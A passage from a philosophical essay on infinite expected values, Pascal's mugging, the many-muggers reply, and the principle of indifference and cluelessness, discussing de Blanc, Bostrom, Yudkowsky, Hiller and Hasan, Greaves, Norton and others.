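The calculations so far have involved one wager and a few opposed hypotheses, but an act might have any number of remote consequences, some wonderful and some terrible. If the list of consequences is finite, those that cancel in pairs can be ignored, because a finite sum has the same total in any order. Cancelling in pairs can fail if the list is infinite and the stakes grow as fast as the probabilities fall.

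Imagine an act with a ½ chance of gaining 2 units, a ¼ chance of losing 4, a ⅛ chance of gaining 8, and so on without end. Each outcome contributes either +1 or −1 to the expected value:

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

Pairing the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives a total of 0. But pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on leaves the first outcome unpaired and gives a total of 1. The pairs cancel exactly either way, and the evidence does not favour either pairing.

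The contributions in this example never get smaller, but Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed in 2004 that the problem can arise even when contributions shrink towards zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes their *Pasadena game*, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even.

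| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In the order of the tosses, the contributions add up to the natural logarithm of 2:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Now take the same numbers in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

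Each gain combines with the loss that follows it. Since 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 is 1/10, the series becomes

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term is now half the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, even though the outcomes and their probabilities haven't changed.

Adding the terms in a different order can change the total. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so one can reach any chosen number by adding gains until the running total passes it, then losses until the total drops below it, and repeating. Because the terms shrink toward zero, the total settles on the chosen number. This is the Riemann rearrangement theorem, and it applies to every series that converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other.

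Nover and Hájek give a reason to doubt that the order of the tosses has any special status, though it may look like the natural one. They imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome, and someone dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same, so its value should be the same.

Kenny Easwaran defends ln 2 on other grounds. If a person fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to ln 2, and Easwaran takes this *weak expectation* to be the game's fair price. Paul Bartha replied with another game that produces the same series but has no weak expectation. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. This objection matters for wagers because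 people can usually make them only once.

Mark Colyvan suggested accepting that the game has no expected value, but the problem then spreads to ordinary choices. Hájek and Michael Smithson describe a person choosing between pizza and Chinese food who gives a minuscule credence to ending up in a Pasadena game. Multiplying the game's series by a tiny probability still gives no expected value, so neither dinner has one.

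Colyvan's *relative expected utility* helps in some cases. It adds up the differences in value between two acts across the possible states of the world, instead of totalling each act's value separately. If a remote hypothesis has the same result whichever dinner the person chooses, the difference is zero and the hypothesis drops out. This form of pairing off is sound because it compares two acts under one hypothesis, without having to match that hypothesis with another. It doesn't help when the acts lead to different results under a remote hypothesis, as they always do under a mirror hypothesis.

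### De Blanc's theorem

Nobody has to play the Pasadena game, and a sensible person might hope that real decisions never resemble it. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that they do for a certain kind of ideal reasoner. This reasoner faces an unknown environment that returns a number for each input, and has seen the results for only finitely many inputs. The proof makes three assumptions:

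- The reasoner gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. A rule is computable if a computer program could work out its output for any input.
- These probabilities do not fall too fast. Some computable function supplies a positive lower limit for each of them. A typical example gives the rule of the nth program a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ.
- Utility has no bound. More exactly, the size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

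The conclusion is that the expected utility of every untested input is undefined.

De Blanc's proof uses a sequence, B(n). For a chosen untested input, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs produces, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B for good, because a program could then use that function to produce a number larger than the maximum for that program. For each value of B, de Blanc constructs a rule that agrees with every result so far and then leads to an outcome with a utility at least that large in size. The probabilities of these rules shrink, but they have computable lower bounds, so infinitely many products of probability and utility have a size of 1 or more. The expected-utility sum therefore cannot converge.

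More observations would not help, because the rules that cause the problem fit everything the reasoner has seen. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that chooses a policy for acting as it continues to receive perceptions. If utility is unbounded only in the positive direction, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If utility is unbounded in both directions, as it would be for someone who takes wagers and counter-wagers of every size seriously, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

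The theorem's conclusion can be avoided by rejecting one of its assumptions. In the later paper, De Blanc says the most questionable one is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Without this assumption the result no longer follows, though expected utility might still diverge for particular utility functions. One can also avoid the result by excluding some computable environments, or by allowing uncomputable utility functions, since some of these are unbounded but still give finite expected values.

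A more flexible theory of infinite sums does not remove the dependence on order. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns values to divergent sums using the hyperreal numbers, in which infinite quantities obey ordinary arithmetic, as they do in the surreals. Ord acknowledges that reordering the terms may give an incompatible answer. Even in a fixed order, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be infinitely positive or infinitely negative, depending on a technical choice made in constructing the hyperreals. If an act's possible outcomes contributed these amounts, that choice, rather than anything about the act, would determine whether the act was infinitely good or infinitely bad.

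De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution. If no outcome can be better or worse than M units, a group of hypotheses with a combined probability of ε can change an expected value by at most εM. We can then ignore remote possibilities without pairing them off. But a bound also means that a further benefit must eventually count for less when there is already a great deal of good in the world. Ord objects that a person who adopts a bound can no longer hold that an additional happy life is equally valuable however many others there are, and that this changes their values even in finite cases.

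The town with the flood barrier has a limit of this kind without adopting any theory. If everything in it is worth $1 billion, ignoring possibilities with a combined probability of one in a million will change the town's estimate by at most $1,000. A wager that counts every person who might ever live has no such obvious limit, so its value may depend on hypotheses that neither its defenders nor its critics have mentioned.

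## Pascal's mugging and the many-muggers reply

A person who puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be is easy to cheat. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger demands Pascal's wallet but has forgotten his gun. He offers to come back the next day with double the money, then raises the offer to ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal still refuses, because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100.

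The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can create any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number and does not mind risk. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. For the wallet, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

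10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Every number here is finite, so Pascal cannot appeal to the puzzles about infinite rewards. He may have gone wrong earlier, when he stopped lowering his credence as the offers rose. He had lowered it while the offers were in livres, but he then gave a single credence for any promise, whatever its size, which let the mugger choose the reward afterwards.

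The name "Pascal's mugging" is older than the dialogue. In the original version, Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

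Yudkowsky was worried about how an AI would respond. He imagined one that used an approximation of *Solomonoff induction*, a method that halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so a threat can mention that many deaths without becoming much more complex. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A person would laugh at the stranger, but a program that only maximised expected value would have no reason to dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky would not have paid either, but he admitted he had no satisfactory solution. He had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006 with Peter de Blanc, who published his theorem about undefined expected utilities a year later.

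### How exact the balance has to be

An obvious answer is that the stranger might kill all those people if he does get the five dollars. Tom McCabe, a commenter on the post, compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. For all anyone knows, typing them could cause enormous suffering in some world outside our own. Nobody avoids it, because it is no more likely to cause suffering than to prevent it.

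Yudkowsky thought this kind of answer worked against Pascal's original wager, where critics can say all the infinite rewards are the same size. He argued that with finite stakes, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly for it to work. An AI that calculated the probabilities instead of assuming they were equal would probably find some difference, and that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would outweigh every other consideration.

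Bostrom's numbers are less extreme, so the cancellation condition allows more imbalance between the probability that paying brings the reward and the probability that refusing does. The wallet is worth one day and the reward is 10¹⁸ days, so Pascal should pay if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 10⁻¹⁸. He puts the first at 10⁻¹⁶, so he can keep his wallet as long as refusing is at least 99% as likely as paying to bring the reward. If the mugger offers 1,000 times as many days and Pascal's credence stays the same, refusing must be at least 99.999% as likely. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two probabilities would have to agree to more decimal places than anyone could write down.

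### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that Pascal can nevertheless treat the two sides as equal. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, they continue Bostrom's dialogue, first ruling out Pascal's other responses to the mugger.

If Pascal gives every promise some minimum probability, the mugger can simply name a large enough reward. So Pascal tries a credence that shrinks as the reward grows. He puts the chance of actually receiving x promised days at

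1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)),

which makes any single promise worth less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his boss, who will have 2ˣ other muggers silently make the same promise. Their number cancels the 1/2ˣ, so each possible value of x now adds almost a millionth of a day once x is large. Since x can be any whole number, the sum is infinite.

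Pascal could choose a credence that falls exponentially, which would make the sum finite again. But his only reason for choosing it would be to keep his wallet, and the boss might have further tricks. He could also refuse to assign a probability, but then he would need to explain why he assigns probabilities to anything else.

At this point a mysterious stranger steps out of the shadows and defends Pascal with the *many-muggers reply*. It has four premises:

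1. The expected value of refusing includes everything that might happen after a refusal, just as the expected value of paying includes everything that might happen after a payment.
2. Pascal gives every possible outcome some probability. He must therefore allow that someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused.
3. The mugger's offer made Pascal count the remote rewards for paying while he left out the remote rewards for refusing.
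4. From Pascal's own position, each remote reward for paying has a counterpart of equal probability and value among the rewards for refusing, so he has no reason to give either group a higher total expected value.

It follows that he can ignore both groups and keep his wallet for the sake of the 10 livres.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility *decision-theoretically salient* when a person has included it in the calculation, either individually or as part of a series. On their account, the mugger's trick is to make only the possibilities on one side salient.

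The argument depends mostly on premise 4. In the dialogue, Pascal first makes the stronger claim that all violations of the laws of nature are equally improbable. The stranger corrects him, because two independent miracles are less probable than one. Pascal needs only the weaker claim that the miracles that might follow a payment match those that might follow a refusal. The stranger accepts that if the totals differed, Pascal might have to take the offer.

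Hiller and Hasan let Pascal discount a possibility only if he finds a symmetrical one that he had overlooked and whose expected value cancels the first. He may not ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. If the mugger draws his attention to a series of possibilities, Pascal needs a symmetrical series that matches it one to one.

Two of their examples fail this condition. A single car journey has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the chance of harm. In the other example, the mugger might be about to knock Pascal out. Pascal could divide the next few seconds into quadrillionths, in each of which the chance of a blow is negligible. But stepping back lowers the chance in every one, so he should count them all and move away.

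Under these conditions, Pascal can keep all of classical decision theory. He still chooses the act with the highest expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. He also keeps remote possibilities in his calculation, where they cancel out, instead of treating their very low probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton and some other philosophers defend treating such probabilities as zero, but Hiller and Hasan think that policy is irrational.

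The reply therefore does not protect against a long shot that has no counterpart. If a fair lottery offered a one in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, a ticket would still be worth Pascal's wallet. Hiller and Hasan have Pascal suggest, as he leaves the alley, that symmetry might return in extreme cases. Someone who saw a coin land heads fifty times in a row might suspect madness or a faulty simulation, and might then expect the prize to be just as likely however the coin landed.

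One-to-one matching also has the problem with infinite lists seen in the Pasadena game. If there are infinitely many remote rewards on each side, a different matching can leave a reward for paying without a partner, which favors paying. The stranger talks of "basically an unlimited number of symmetrical possibilities", so he faces this problem. A bound on utility could remove it, but a low enough bound would block the mugging without appeal to other muggers.

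### What the mugger's word is worth

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Hiller and Hasan, whose paper appeared in print only in August 2025. But earlier discussions of the mugging contain an objection to premise 4: the mugger has actually spoken, and his counterparts have not.

Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least slightly in favour of what he asserts. When commenters on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the threat might be too weak as evidence to matter, Yudkowsky replied that no evidence could be that weak. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful version of the argument in the comments on Sanjay's Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* (2022). Some philosophers think that someone's testimony is in itself a reason to believe it. Shiller argued that even if these philosophers are almost certainly wrong, nobody should be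 completely sure of that, so real testimony deserves slightly more weight than testimony we have made up ourselves.

Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in light of evidence. A being with unlimited powers would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet, so the offer is much more likely to come from an ordinary crook. Hearing it should therefore lower Pascal's credence that the speaker has magic powers.

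They are surely right about this, but Pascal also needs to know whether a vast reward is more likely to follow payment or refusal. Suppose Pascal considers four hypotheses equally improbable before the mugger speaks. In the table, which uses invented chances, an ordinary crook is hundreds of times as likely as a magician to make the offer, and a magician who rewards payment is twice as likely to make it as one who secretly rewards refusal.

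| Hypothesis | Chance of hearing the offer | Relative weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger has powers and rewards payment | 2 in a million | 2 |
| The mugger has powers and rewards refusal | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Someone else has powers and rewards payment | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 |
| Someone else has powers and rewards refusal | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 |

The mugger's words have made his own powers much less credible than someone else's. But the hypotheses about someone else cancel out, and the remaining two favour paying, with a total of 1,002 against 1,001 for refusing.

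If Pascal's total credence in a reward for paying is 10⁻¹⁶, this imbalance is about 10⁻¹⁹. With 10¹⁸ days on offer, the imbalance is worth a tenth of a day, less than the wallet, so Pascal should walk away. If the mugger offered 1,000 times as much and Pascal's credences did not change, it would be worth about 100 days and Pascal should pay. The many-muggers reply can therefore still work despite a small amount of evidence from testimony when the offer is fixed, but it fails if the mugger can keep raising the offer without losing credibility.

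One might instead think that a magician who makes such an offer is probably testing people and will reward those who refuse. The imbalance would then favour refusal. But if the reward were large enough, Pascal would have to sacrifice almost anything to keep his wallet, and his reason for keeping it would be as strange as the one the mugger gave for handing it over.

A mugger's testimony can also be stronger than it is in the alley case. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and always kept his word. Another replied that a sudden illness causing compulsive lying would still explain the new threat far better than magic would. That is true, but a good record must make the threat slightly more credible than its opposite, and a slight difference is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

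The argument may not need a mugger. A participant in the online discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* doubts that a few easily made, familiar statements change anyone's probabilities much, and points out that people who are vulnerable to the argument could mug themselves just by thinking of some act that might, by magic, save a vast number of lives. If so, the remote possibilities have to balance for every choice a person makes, including those where nobody has said anything.

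The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the prior probability of the threat instead of setting a mirror hypothesis against it. His *leverage penalty* reduces the probability of being in a position to decide the fate of N others roughly in proportion to N, because very few people can ever be in that position. The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number.

### Better uses for the wallet

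Even if the mugger's testimony makes paying him slightly better than refusing, Pascal might have a better use for the money. The mugger claims that rewards of this size are possible and that giving him the wallet is a good way to get one. Pascal can allow for the first claim while doubting the second. If magic can produce 10¹⁸ happy days, 10 livres might achieve more if Pascal gave them to someone who is seriously looking for such magic, or to a later stranger who can prove that he has it.

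A commenter on Sanjay's post argued along these lines, and added that the value of these other uses of the money would rise as the mugger promised more. A world where someone can create a larger reward probably offers more than one way of obtaining it. If two uses of the money could bring the same vast reward, Pascal should choose whichever is more likely to succeed. This argument does not depend on an exact balance, because the other uses compete with paying the mugger and don't have to cancel out its value.

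Another commenter objected that the mugger can always name a number large enough to beat the alternative, because what Pascal gives up does not depend on what the mugger promises. The two disagreed about whether the stakes elsewhere rise with the promise, and neither had much evidence. The objector then changed the example so that the money in the wallet could buy only cars, clothes and houses from one particular shop, which removes the rivals. The first commenter thought the new example was misleading, but conceded that, with enough assumptions of this kind, one should probably prefer a one in 10 billion chance of 10¹⁵ units of value to a single unit for certain.

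The argument from better uses also gives Pascal no reason to keep the money for himself. If he turns the mugger down because someone else has a better chance of achieving something enormous, he should give the money to that person. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who exploits this by suggesting to a descendant of Pascal's in a pub that he buy the mugger a pint. The mugger's case requires no belief in magic, because it rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and the realistic, though tiny, chance that everyday acts will affect it.

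According to Hiller and Hasan, Balfour's argument implies that people who maximise expected utility should devote even their smallest decisions to the long-term wellbeing of humanity. They say their own reply works against this argument only if the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts. They believe that at least some do, but leave the reasons for another occasion. They need to give those reasons because they hold that, in their example of the car journey, the tiny chance of doing harm is not symmetrical.

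### The reversal test

Sanjay wrote his post in response to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said in a podcast interview that no decision theory avoids chasing minuscule chances of enormous value without having some other very counterintuitive implication. Sanjay answered that people should take such a chance if it is real. But he thought that in practice they would almost never have good reason to believe the act made the enormous benefit any more likely.

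He proposed a "Reversal/Inconsistency Test" to identify these cases. If an argument seems to support two incompatible acts equally well, one should treat it as a Pascal's mugging and ignore it. Bostrom's mugging is such an argument, because there might be an unseen "anti-mugger" who would reward Pascal even more generously for refusing.

The test does not depend on the probabilities being low. Sanjay imagines that Cassie has made 100 very specific predictions, all correct, and now predicts that her country will probably explode. The inhabitants can save it by all stamping the correct foot at the same time, but stamping the wrong one will destroy it at once, and nobody knows which foot is correct. Sanjay concludes that they should ignore a politician who campaigns for the left foot.

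A commenter pointed out that standing still would be a mistake. If the country has perhaps a 70% to 90% chance of exploding anyway, a stamp with a 50% chance of saving it is a great improvement. The arguments for the left foot and the right foot are equally good, but both are arguments against standing still. Sanjay had treated the rivalry between the two feet as a reason to do nothing, which only a mirror of sufficient weight could provide. When the commenter raised this, Sanjay could no longer remember his reasoning.

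He also applied the test to AI safety research, assuming that human-level AI had only a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years. Work done so far in advance might make AI less safe, for example by speeding up its development, so he concluded that the problem in this scenario was "unactionable". One commenter replied that people who work towards a goal are generally more likely to bring it about than to prevent it. The commenter gave the example of an armed robber, who might intend to shoot only people who hand over their wallets but is more likely to shoot those who refuse, so it makes sense to hand the wallet over. In both cases, the opposite possibility is easy to describe, but the evidence supports it less.

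Shiller's point about testimony is a further objection to the test, because it gives the real mugger a slight advantage over the imaginary one. Sanjay replied that he could set the anti-mugger's payment high enough to outweigh any difference in probability.

As another commenter noticed, this reply proves too much, because we could use the same reasoning against any act. A demon might torture everyone on Earth forever if someone gives money to an animal charity, and by Sanjay's reasoning we can imagine torture bad enough to outweigh the good the charity does.

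Hiller and Hasan's version avoids this result because no one can choose the payoffs on one side only. A demon who punishes people for giving has a counterpart who punishes them for not giving. If the two are equally probable and their punishments equally severe, they cancel out, and the donor can decide based on what the charity achieves. But the donor has only imagined these demons and still needs a reason to think them equally probable.

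## When opposite hypotheses deserve equal probability

The donor's most likely reason for treating the two demons as equally probable is the *principle of indifference*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It requires equal credence in hypotheses that are evidentially symmetric, meaning that a person's evidence gives no more reason to believe one than another.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates the rule with a coin. Someone is about to flip it, and you don't know whether it is fair. A credence of ½ in heads seems the only acceptable one, because any other number would be arbitrary.

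The principle of indifference determines how probable the hypotheses are relative to each other, but not how probable they are together. The donor might think there is one chance in a trillion that one of the two demons exists. Indifference then gives each demon half of that chance. When the stakes are equal, a counter-wager requires only that the two probabilities be equal, however small they are.

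### The old lady and the dictator

Greaves uses the principle to answer an objection that James Lenman raised in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Most of an act's consequences lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them. Lenman concluded that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

Even a trivial act can have enormous effects. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when they both get to places for the rest of the day, and they speed up or delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up and has different descendants, one of whom might become a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

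Walking past the old lady also affects who meets whom and when. Any story in which helping leads to the dictator therefore has a counterpart in which walking past does, through the same kinds of delays and chance meetings. Greaves thinks it is intuitively clear that two such stories deserve exactly the same credence. If that credence is r and the dictator does D units of harm, the two stories change the expected value of helping, compared with walking past, by

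−rD + rD = 0.

The same reasoning applies to every other effect of this kind, so only the foreseeable effects, such as the old lady's safe crossing, affect expected value. Greaves calls this uncertainty *simple* cluelessness and thinks it harmless. She contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

An effect is "foreseeable" here if we have clear reason to think it more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. For example, a one in a billion chance of injuring the old lady counts if helping her makes the injury more likely.

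Greaves's calculation also requires much less knowledge than estimating the expected value of each act separately, because a person choosing between two acts needs only the difference between their expected values. Fred Feldman had argued that expected values leave us even more clueless than actual consequences do, because he thought we would have to make those separate estimates.

### Expected effects cancel, actual effects do not

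Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that the good and bad effects of helping almost certainly won't balance out over the centuries.

A walker starts at zero and moves one unit up or down at each step, with equal probability. The average position over many walks is zero, but few walks end there. From position S, the next step changes the squared position to (S + 1)² or (S − 1)², which average S² + 1. Each step therefore adds 1 to the expected square. After n steps the expected square is n, so the typical distance from zero is about √n. The average distance is slightly smaller, about 0.8√n.

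| Steps | Average position | Average distance from zero | Chance of ending exactly at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 798 | 0.08% |

Each step can represent one unforeseeable effect of helping, with all the effects equally large and each as likely to be good as bad. Most of these effects cancel out, so a million of them leave a net difference of only about 800 units, but this difference grows as the number of effects increases. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon die away. Greaves replies that an act changes the identities of more people with each generation.

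Suppose that helping the old lady is itself worth 1 unit and also has a million unforeseeable effects of 1 unit each, every one as likely to be good as bad. The chance that helping leads to a better history than walking past is then about 50.04%. The expected value of helping is still exactly 1 unit, because the unforeseeable effects have an expected value of zero. A person can therefore have a sound reason to help her while having almost no idea whether it will turn out for the best.

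Critics of wagers need only a claim about expectations, that neither the unintended good nor the unintended harm is more likely to outweigh the other. They sometimes say that the two will "even out", but as a prediction this is very likely to be false.

Lenman anticipated this move and called it "a sophistry". He thought an expected value of zero means something different when we are totally ignorant of massive consequences than when we know there won't be any. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that something can be significant without changing our verdict about an act, because it may call for a different attitude instead. Someone might reasonably feel uneasy about an act with huge unknown effects and still have no reason to choose another.

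### The problem of multiple partitions

Lenman also rejects the principle of indifference itself, as many philosophers do. Greaves accepts that her argument depends on some form of it. Without one, we could not criticise someone who is 90% confident that helping, rather than walking past, produces the dictator, but who admits there is no reason to favour that story.

The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of ½. If you list ten colours instead, red gets 1/10. Philosophers call this the *problem of multiple partitions*, where a partition is a way of dividing the possibilities so that exactly one of them is true.

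The anonymous manuscript of 1737 raised a version of this problem against Pascal's coin toss, and adding more gods illustrates it. If the only possibilities are Pascal's God and no god, the principle of indifference gives Pascal's God a probability of ½. If ten other gods are also possible, that probability falls to 1/12.

One response is to apply the principle of indifference only to natural partitions. Greaves thinks this deals with the example of the books' colours, where no partition is especially natural. For instance, nothing determines whether turquoise should count as a separate colour from blue and green. The principle then gives no answer, which seems right. But some quantities have several measures that look equally natural.

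*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) discusses a case from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between ½ and 2. If we spread our credence evenly over this range, there is a ⅔ chance that the glass contains more water than wine, because the interval from 1 to 2 makes up two thirds of the range. But the ratio of wine to water is also between ½ and 2, and spreading credence evenly over that ratio gives a ⅔ chance that there is more wine than water. These conclusions cannot both be right, and neither ratio is a more natural measure than the other, since swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other.

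### White's defence

Roger White argued in 2010 that such paradoxes come from careless judgements of symmetry, not from the principle of indifference. His argument can be adapted to the books. Suppose your evidence is symmetric between "red" and "not red", and also between "red" and "blue". If symmetry carries over from pair to pair, your evidence is also symmetric between "blue" and "not red". But a blue book is only one kind of book that is not red, so your evidence clearly favours "not red". This contradiction arises before anyone assigns a credence, so at least one of the judgements of symmetry must be wrong, whether or not we accept the principle.

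A critic can deny that symmetry between neighbours in a series carries over to its ends. Suppose a row of colour samples runs from red to blue in steps too small to see. A witness to a robbery could not say which of two neighbouring samples better matches the getaway car, but could easily rule out one end of the row. White can answer that the books involve no such steps.

A more serious difficulty is that "no more reason to believe one than the other" can mean either that the evidence supports two hypotheses equally or that it gives us no way to compare them. If "red" and "not red" are incomparable, the steps in White's argument do not follow. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence fails.

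Even so, critics who invent a god to cancel out Pascal's God need a stronger principle than White's. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes the two principles. The weaker one, which Keynes and White both support, requires equal credence in evidentially symmetric hypotheses but does not specify which hypotheses are symmetric. The stronger one adds that when a person has no evidence, all the possibilities they recognise are symmetric. A critic who says that two gods are equally probable because we know nothing about either is using the stronger principle, which the book example makes very hard to accept. Greaves needs only the weaker principle and the judgement that her two stories about the dictator are symmetric.

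She argues that some cases are clear, though she does not claim to know exactly which restricted principle is correct. She also argues that rejecting all reasoning of this kind would mean giving up too much. Medical researchers, for example, often interpret a trial by starting from a "flat" prior, which treats the possible results as equally probable before the data come in. People who rejected indifference entirely would have no grounds for trusting their doctors about what a test result means.

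*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) takes a similar view with less confidence in the principle. According to its abstract, we cannot defend the principle independently, but giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. If so, Lenman's objection is no special problem for consequentialists. This does not show that the principle is true, and a critic who uses it against a wager still has to explain why the case at hand is one of the clear ones.

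### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton keeps the principle of indifference but gives up the assumption that probabilities can describe complete ignorance. He thinks a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, which he calls I, in every claim that could be either true or false.

In Keynes's example, a man comes from an unknown country. Listing the options as France, Ireland and Great Britain suggests a probability of ⅓ for France, but listing them as France and the British Isles suggests ½. On Norton's view, an ignorant person assigns the same degree of belief, I, to France, to Ireland and to the British Isles. This involves no contradiction because I is not a number, and two I's do not add up to anything larger.

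Norton supports this view with a story about a secret message. In one code book, the number 6 means "sea", and in another it means "not sea". Someone who knows nothing about the matter expects to use the first book, then learns that the second is in use. Their degree of belief in message 6 should stay the same, so they must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree. Norton applies this reasoning to compound messages such as "land or sea", and adds the rule that a claim never has less support than one that implies it. All messages then get the same degree of belief, apart from those that are true or false by logic alone.

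This would be a problem for both sides in a dispute over a wager. Nobody can multiply the value of salvation by I, so a person who was completely ignorant about the gods could not calculate expected values for Pascal's wager and a counter-wager that might cancel each other out.

But we are seldom this ignorant. Norton allows equal probabilities where we know enough to pick out the right partition, and points out that a die's physical symmetry is usually what justifies them. The old lady's case is somewhat similar. We know roughly how small delays affect conception, and nothing in that process makes a delay from helping her more likely to produce a dictator than a delay from walking past.

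Norton also argues against ignorance probabilities on the grounds that different symmetries can make incompatible demands. Suppose you know only that a number x is between 0 and 1. You could equally describe it by the number 1 − x, and your credences should look the same under either description. That requires a ½ chance that x is below 0.5. But you could also describe it by 1 − √(2x − x²), which also runs between 0 and 1 and turns back into x if you apply the formula again. Treating this description and x alike requires a ½ chance that x is below about 0.29. Together, the two requirements leave no probability for numbers between 0.29 and 0.5, and Norton shows that a family of such descriptions leaves no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

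Comparing two acts avoids this problem because it involves only one exchange, of one act for the other. In the wine and water case, if exchanging the two liquids makes no difference to the evidence, then "more water than wine" and "more wine than water" must each have a probability of ½. This does not determine the probability of any narrower range of ratios, which is where the paradox began. Likewise, a counter-wager requires only that two opposite hypotheses be equally probable, not a complete distribution over everything that might happen.

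### Two chairs

People who accept the principle may still doubt that it ever applies, because real choices are never perfectly symmetric. When someone chooses between two similar chairs, one is slightly closer and takes less energy to reach. One looks a little older and is more likely to have splinters. One may be nearer to a conversation that the sitter could overhear, with unpredictable results. Even the choice between conceiving a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday is not quite symmetric, because it affects which weekday the birth is likely to fall on, and hospital care may be better on some days than on others.

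In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) makes this objection to Greaves's own example. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and they might grow up to be more charitable and join movements whose long-term effects are very hard to judge. Yim concludes that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness does not hold. Hearing about a kind act seems much less likely to make the children less charitable, so this story has no equally probable opposite.

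Yim is right that the choice as a whole is not symmetric, but parts of it may be. In the grandchildren story, the effect comes from the example the stranger sets, while in the dictator story it comes from a delay of a few seconds. Evidence that kindness spreads makes the first effect foreseeable, but it is no reason to think the delay is more likely to produce a dictator than to prevent one. We can therefore count the effect of the example and still treat the possible effects of the delay as cancelling out.

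The symmetry here is in your evidence about the chairs, which may themselves differ. One may well be older, but if you have only glanced at them and cannot tell which, its age gives you no reason to choose either.

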